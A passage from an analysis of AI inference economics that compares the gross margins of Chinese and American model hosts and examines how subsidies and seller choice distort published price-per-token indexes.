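The company's accounts stop at the end of 2025, but some operating figures have improved since then. Average daily volume rose from 163 billion tokens in December 2025 to 579 billion in April 2026. Paying customers made up 44 percent of active users in the first four months of 2026, up from 13 percent in 2025. Monthly revenue from abroad passed $1 million in May, more than three times the overseas revenue for all of 2025.

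These figures do not show that SiliconFlow's margin has turned positive. More than half the volume now comes from customers that use over a trillion tokens a month, and they can usually negotiate low prices. In June the company signed a five-year computing contract, which may lower its rent but commits it to paying for longer.

SiliconFlow can afford to keep losing money on tokens. 经济参考报 calculates that its cash and deposits at the end of 2025 would have lasted about 18 months at that year's rate of spending. It has since raised far more, in a round of over 2 billion yuan ($294 million) whose investors include SenseTime and China Unicom, according to Hu's *SiliconFlow does AI integration*. Coverage of the June application, including 王's *中国最大的独立生态词元供应商硅基流动递表港交所*, lists both as shareholders, so at least some of this money may have arrived before the filing. Two billion yuan is more than 20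 times the public cloud loss for 2025, vouchers included.

### PPLabs and the approach to break-even

PPLabs rents computing from many suppliers and resells it. According to Lee's *PPLabs eyes capital refresh as losses linger on heavy investments*, its AI cloud business took in 119 million yuan in 2025 and cost 132 million to run. That business's gross margin improved from −95.1 percent in 2024 to −10.7 percent in 2025. The company as a whole reported a gross margin of 9.4 percent because most of its revenue came from an older business that delivers video and other content from computers near the user.

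The AI cloud business combines GPU rental with sales of tokens through model APIs, so the −10.7 percent isn't a clean measure of token prices either. Token volume gives only a rough idea of the split. PPLabs handled 271 billion tokens a day at the end of 2025. If it had handled that many every day of the year and earned SiliconFlow's 0.80 yuan per million, tokens would have brought in about 79 million yuan, or two-thirds of AI cloud revenue. Volume was lower earlier in the year, so the share would be smaller at that price, but at twice the price tokens could account for nearly all of the revenue.

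PPLabs came much closer than SiliconFlow to covering the cost of its growth. Between 2024 and 2025, each extra yuan of AI cloud revenue at PPLabs came with about 1.03 yuan of extra cost. At SiliconFlow, each extra yuan of public cloud revenue came with 2.13 yuan of extra cost, not counting vouchers. Growth had therefore done little to improve SiliconFlow's underlying economics by the end of 2025, unless much of the added cost was for machines it leased for customers who arrived in 2026.

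Higher utilisation may explain part of the difference. 黄 reports in *二次递表港交所，派欧云想借AI推理热潮重讲IPO故事* PPLabs' claim that its GPU utilisation exceeded 75 percent in 2025 because it could send work from busy regions to quiet ones. If that figure applies to the AI cloud business, break-even is about 83 percent by the formula above.

DataCanvas, another Chinese company that has applied to list in Hong Kong, provides a partial check. It charges for metered computing, which may include few token sales, but it also pays for machines that customers aren't using. The gross margin of its computing cloud rose from negative in the first half of 2025 to 2.5 percent a year later, according to 每经网's *九章云极冲刺港股IPO* (2026), a promotional article. The company's utilisation rose from 56 percent at the end of 2025 to nearly 80 percent in June 2026.

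At least one Chinese company reports a gross profit from a business that includes model APIs. The cloud company Qiniu (七牛智能) says in its half-year results, *截至2026年6月30日止六个月中期业绩公告* (2026), that new gross profit from its AI cloud helped halve its loss. That business also includes AI infrastructure projects, so the gross profit may not come from the APIs.

### American hosts and the discounters of 2023

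Outside estimates put gross margin at about 50 percent for Fireworks and 45 percent for Together. SemiAnalysis had guessed in February 2024 that both were breaking even or making a slight profit on Mixtral. The newer estimates also suggest that neither company sells inference below cost, but they cover each company's whole business, and Together earns most of its revenue from renting out GPUs.

Suppose rental provides 60 percent of Together's revenue. If rental has a 30 percent margin, tokens and everything else must have a margin of about 68 percent for the overall margin to be 45 percent. If rental's margin is 60 percent, the margin on the rest is only 22 or 23 percent. The rest would lose money only if rental's margin were above 75 percent, which seems high for a business whose main cost is chips. If the 45 percent estimate is roughly right, it is therefore some evidence that Together's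 token business as a whole covers its costs, but it is of little use for judging the price of any one model.

The later history of the companies that undercut Mistral in December 2023 is less informative. Anyscale stopped shared token sales, and DeepInfra raised its price. OpenRouter, which had offered Mixtral for free, became a marketplace so widely used that 七牛智能 cites its traffic as a measure of demand for Chinese models. These companies had other products or investors to support them, so their survival does not prove that the early prices covered costs.

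### Why the margins differ

| Business | Period | Gross margin | Revenue includes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiliconFlow public cloud | 2025 | −119% | shared tokens, dedicated instances | listing application |
| PPLabs AI cloud | 2025 | −10.7% | model APIs, GPU rental | listing application |
| DataCanvas computing cloud | first half of 2026 | +2.5% | metered computing | listing application |
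| Together | recent estimate | about 45% | mostly GPU rental | outside estimate |
| Fireworks | recent estimate | about 50% | whole company | outside estimate |

Chinese hosts face fierce price competition at home. 黄 describes repeated price cuts by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine, all of which can make money on other cloud services. Cheng attributes SiliconFlow's losses to this price war, but low prices can't explain all of them. According to figures from the research firm IDC, reported by Hu, Chinese companies used 1.94 quadrillion tokens through hosted models in 2025, and public cloud providers earned 3.07 billion yuan from such services. If the two figures cover roughly the same market, the average revenue was about 1.58 yuan per million tokens, twice what SiliconFlow earned. Even at that average, SiliconFlow would have recovered only about half its costs, including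 vouchers, so its high cost per token mattered at least as much as its low prices.

Scale helps explain that cost. SiliconFlow handled about 100 billion tokens a day on average in 2025, while DeepSeek handled 776 billion on the day for which it published figures. DeepSeek also concentrated its traffic on two models, whereas SiliconFlow had supported more than 170 by June 2026, though not necessarily all at once. A host can batch requests together only if they are for the same model, so a large catalogue divides the traffic into smaller batches, which cost more per token. By April 2026 SiliconFlow's volume was approaching DeepSeek's earlier level, which should have lowered SiliconFlow's cost per token if the new traffic went to a few popular models.

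American hosts may also earn higher margins because standard models make up less of their sales. Hu notes that Together, Fireworks and Baseten have all expanded into customised models and dedicated machines. Customers can't easily compare prices for customised models, and those who reserve machines take on the risk of leaving them idle. SiliconFlow's accounts show how much margins can vary by product. It earned 82.5 percent on software installations but lost heavily on its cloud. If Fireworks has a similar mix, it could have a 50 percent margin overall while earning very little, or even losing money, on standard open-weight models.

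The difference between filed accounts and estimates may matter just as much. SiliconFlow had to disclose where it booked the computing it gave away, so readers can include that expense when they calculate its margin. Estimates for private companies rarely include that detail, and the figures may come from someone who wants to attract investors. SiliconFlow included only 37 percent of its computing bill in its gross margin. If Fireworks gave away computing in the same proportion and booked it as marketing, including it would reduce a 50 percent margin to about 5 percent. There is no evidence that Fireworks does this, but its estimated margin would be the same if it did.

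## How subsidies affect the measured fall in price per token

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from less than twofold to fiftyfold a year. These estimates are based on prices, so they also include any change in sellers' margins. Prices fall faster than costs when subsidies are growing, and more slowly when subsidies are shrinking. SiliconFlow's and PPLabs' accounts suggest that their subsidies shrank in 2025, with costs falling faster than prices.

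### How the indexes work

A price index tracks the price of a fixed level of model capability over time, usually by finding the cheapest model that reaches a chosen test score at each date. Appenzeller (2024) did this for the venture capital firm a16z in *Welcome to LLMflation*, using a general-knowledge test called MMLU. In November 2021, only OpenAI's GPT-3 scored at least 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Together charged $0.06 per million tokens for a small Llama model that also scored at least 42. The price had fallen a thousandfold, or tenfold a year.

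In 2025 the research group Epoch AI applied a similar method to six benchmarks and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) put the annual fall very roughly at a factor of 5 to 10. It called the earlier analysis less than ideal evidence, partly because it left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave a figure of 13 times a year.

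The newest figure measures the cost of completing a task, which can fall even when the price per token rises. In one of Epoch AI's examples, reaching a score of about 27 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

A hedonic index uses the prices of all models on sale, not just the cheapest, and estimates how much of each price reflects capability. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted this equation to thousands of list prices:

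**log price = constant + β × capability + month effect**

The month effects measure the price of constant capability, which fell by about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026 (95 percent interval, 10 to 59 percent). An index that followed each existing model's price fell by only 7 percent a year. Nearly all the fall in the price of constant capability came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

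Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted exponential curves to 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, divided into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, so they fell by factors of only 1.9 and 1.6 a year. The curves explain only 19 and 31 percent of the variation. The tiers are also based partly on price, so a model that becomes much cheaper can move to another tier and drop out of the trend. These half-lives therefore describe the prices of market segments more than the price of a fixed capability.

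| Index | Period | Basis of comparison | Price used | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021–2024 | MMLU score | cheapest model and seller found | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2021–2025 | score on one of six benchmarks | developer's own, or median host | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | benchmark score | cheapest host | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | 2025–2026 | estimated capability | sellers' list prices | 1.7-fold |
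| Du | 2020–2026 | market tier | developers' and marketplace prices | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, so a model that uses more tokens counts as more expensive.

### The choice of seller

The measured price of a model can depend heavily on which seller is counted. Within days of Mixtral's release, the lowest price for its output tokens, excluding free offers, was about a seventh of what Mistral charged, and the cost of serving the model cannot have fallen that much in a week.

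For that week, an index would record Mixtral's price per million output tokens as $1.96 if it used the developer's own price, about $0.55 if it used the median of the other hosts, and $0.27 if it used the cheapest paid offer. Epoch AI's 2025 rules would select Mistral's own price, so the result would not capture the price war. For Llama models, which had no developer API, the rules would select the median host, so a single heavily subsidised seller would have little effect. Subsidies could affect the estimates by Appenzeller and by Gundlach and colleagues more, because both look for the lowest price.

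The gap also depends on the weight given to input tokens. Epoch AI counts three input tokens for each output token, which makes Mistral's weighted price $0.98. If DeepInfra charged $0.27 for input as well as output, the gap is 3.6-fold rather than sevenfold.

The cheapest host may also provide a worse service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts of the same open-weight models and found that more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but that price did not indicate answer quality. An index that assigns every host the model's official benchmark score can therefore record a loss of quality as a fall in price.

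Some indexes also keep subsidised prices after the subsidy ends. Epoch AI added a model to its trend only if it was cheaper than every earlier model that met the standard, so the trend could not include later price rises. Gundlach and colleagues excluded free offers, which they took to be promotions, but they also excluded price rises that occurred when cheap hosts dropped old models, reasoning that these rises did not reflect technical change. That is probably true, but if the earlier price was below cost, the fall to that price did not reflect technical change either. An index that keeps only new lows would retain DeepInfra's $0.27 price for Mixtral and ignore the later doubling.

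### Separating margin from cost

The definition of gross margin gives the correction:

**price = serving cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

For two dates, this becomes:

**fall in price = fall in cost × (1 − later margin) ÷ (1 − earlier margin)**

If the margin drops from 50 percent to −119 percent, the figure for SiliconFlow's public cloud, the price falls by a factor of 2.19 ÷ 0.50, or about 4.4, even if cost does not change. If the measured price fell tenfold while the margin dropped this much, cost fell only by a factor of about 2.3.

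The effect on a yearly rate depends on how long the index runs.

| Change in gross margin | Total fall in price at constant cost | Yearly equivalent over seven months | Yearly equivalent over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 5.0-fold | 16-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 50% to 0% | 2.0-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 50% to −119% | 4.4-fold | 13-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0% to −119% | 2.2-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.3-fold |

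If prices fell tenfold a year for three years while margins went from 50 to −119 percent, costs would still have fallen sixfold a year. Subsidies can distort short trends much more. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4o on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. At that pace, the price would fall more than a thousandfold in a year, but a subsidy that halved the final price would be enough to triple the yearly rate.

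A developer that cuts its margin from 90 to 50 percent lowers its price more than a host that goes from 50 to −119 percent, if costs stay the same. Ordinary competition can therefore distort a price index as much as a subsidy can. Suppose GPT-3's $60 price included a 90 percent margin and Together sold its Llama model at cost. Over Appenzeller's three years, cost would have fallen a hundredfold, or 4.6-fold a year, while price fell a thousandfold without any subsidy. Appenzeller lists thinner margins, caused by competition between hosts of open models, among six reasons for the fall but does not estimate their size.

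A constant percentage subsidy does not change the rate at which prices fall. If hosts always sell at a −119 percent margin, their price is always 46 percent of cost, so a tenfold fall in cost produces a tenfold fall in price. The subsidy does affect forecasts of when AI will become cheaper than a human worker. Replacing the subsidised price with the true cost delays that date by about four months if cost falls tenfold a year, but by about 18 months at Zhu's slower rate.

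Margin cuts cannot sustain a long fall in prices. A host that starts with a 50 percent margin and cuts its price tenfold each year, with no fall in costs, has a margin of −400 percent after one year and −4,900 percent after two. After three years, its price is a thousandth of the original and covers only 1/500 of its costs. A thousandfold fall in price must therefore come mostly from lower costs, unless the original margin was enormous.

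### Which way margins have moved

Outside estimates put Together's and Fireworks' gross margins on Mixtral at around zero in early 2024, and later put each company's overall gross margin at 45 to 50 percent. If their margins on tokens rose by the same amount, their cost per token fell by about twice the factor that their price per token did.

The Chinese companies' accounts also suggest that an index based on their prices would have understated the fall in cost between 2024 and 2025. If the mix of products on SiliconFlow's public cloud stayed the same, its cost per unit fell 1.7 times as much as its price, or 1.1 times as much after including free vouchers. The corresponding figure for PPLabs' AI cloud business is 1.8.

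Zhu's finding that the prices of existing models barely change also suggests that margins tend to rise after a model's release. If a seller breaks even at first and keeps its price while better software and chips halve its costs, its margin rises from zero to 50 percent. This would not help a host that is also losing its traffic.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of margins by analyzing open-weight models separately. They argued that competition prevents hosts from charging much more than the cost of the GPUs, so the trend in open-model prices should mainly reflect technical progress. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year for all models on the price-performance frontier and 4.6-fold for open ones. On a mathematics test, it fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold, respectively. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed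 a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and smaller models.

The method guards against high markups but not against changing subsidies. If open-model hosts' margins fell from 50 percent to zero over the about 19 months the data cover, the algorithmic figure for GPQA Diamond drops from 3.2-fold to 2.1-fold a year. If margins rose from zero to 50 percent, it increases to 5.0-fold. The accounts and estimates above make an upward correction more plausible than a downward one, though the cheapest host at each date may not have followed the general pattern.

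The statistical uncertainty is at least as large. Before the hardware adjustment, the 90 percent interval for the fall in price of open models on GPQA Diamond is 2.2- to 9.6-fold a year. Adding models that are not on the frontier cuts the estimate to 1.2-fold, and the interval then includes the possibility that prices rose.

Du argues that competition became the main cause of falling prices in May 2024, the date of the strongest break in the trend according to a statistical test. The evidence for this is weak. Du searched for the date with the largest test statistic but reported an ordinary p-value of 0.005, which doesn't account for the search. A standard correction would put the result near the 5 percent threshold. Du associates the break with events that include the releases of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, but new models can be cheaper because they cost less to run, and Du has no margin data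 to separate this effect from competition. Du also attributes essentially the whole fall in cost to software and architecture, but that estimate is a residual in price data, which would also include any cuts in margins.

### The price rises of 2026

Zhu's price index stopped falling in 2026. It rose by about 5 percent between January and July, with an interval from a 17 percent fall to a 32 percent rise. By August, DeepSeek had raised the price of V4-Flash output from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times.

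A subsidy could explain these figures. If $0.66 just covers the serving cost, the old price had a margin of −136 percent. But according to DeepSeek's own data, R1 output cost about $0.30 to serve in February 2025. If V4-Flash costs no more to serve than R1 did then, the old price covered at least 93 percent of the cost, and a 7 percent increase would have ended the subsidy. DeepSeek instead raised the price by 136 percent off-peak and 371 percent at peak.

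A chip shortage explains the peak premium better than an effort to stop losing money, because a shortage gives a company a reason to charge twice as much in busy hours. It can also raise the off-peak price, since DeepSeek has used its servers for research at night and gives up some of that research when it sells more tokens. Demand was growing elsewhere, with SiliconFlow's daily volume rising 3.6-fold between December 2025 and April 2026. DeepSeek may also simply have decided to earn a higher margin.

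In *AI Token Futures Market*, Xing (2026) argued that excess capacity had led sellers to price tokens below marginal cost, and predicted that growing demand would make prices rebound at times between 2025 and 2027. The timing fits DeepSeek's price increase, but Xing presents no cost data. Excess capacity can explain prices below average serving cost, and those prices should rise again once the machines are full. But it gives a host no reason to charge less than marginal cost.

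GPU rents and other hosts' margins would help show whether DeepSeek raised its prices because chips became scarce or only because it ended its own subsidy. If chips became scarce, rents should have risen, and hosts without long leases should have raised their prices too. If DeepSeek was only ending its subsidy, other hosts' costs should have been unaffected. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Chips could still have been scarce, because rents can rise even while each new generation offers better value.

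### Measuring cost directly

Benchmarks of serving cost do not use token prices, so hosts' margins do not affect them. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX is the most useful example here because it covers R1, the model for which DeepSeek published its own costs.

DeepSeek's service cost about $0.30 per million output tokens in February 2025, or $0.11 per million input and output tokens combined. SemiAnalysis's lowest figure, using July 2026 chip costs, is $0.06. These figures imply that the cost fell about 3.1-fold a year if the $0.06 covers only output tokens, or 1.6-fold if it covers input tokens too. The improvement would be larger after adjusting for the newer system's higher speed and smaller after adjusting for its lower precision.

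These benchmarks depend on two assumptions that hosts may not meet.

- **Utilisation.** A benchmark measures a system that always has requests to process. A host that is busy 40 percent of the time would pay $0.15 per million tokens instead of $0.06. DeepSeek's figures already include idle time, so comparing them with a benchmark exaggerates the fall in cost.
- **Hardware prices.** The fall in H100 rents between 2023 and October 2024 cut the cost of a host renting at market rates by three-quarters, even if its machines produced no more tokens. Part of that fall was probably a cut in the margins of the companies that own the chips. Using the same hourly cost at both dates isolates the technical improvement, but it does not give the price that a host actually paid.

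The fall in serving costs can also be estimated from output per chip, without relying on token prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Combined with the 49 percent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, this suggests that the cost of serving falls about 2.6-fold a year, within the range from the R1 comparison. The result is rough because the two estimates cover different periods. If it is right, better models and thinner margins would have to account for the remaining factor of nearly four in a tenfold yearly fall in the price of a fixed capability.
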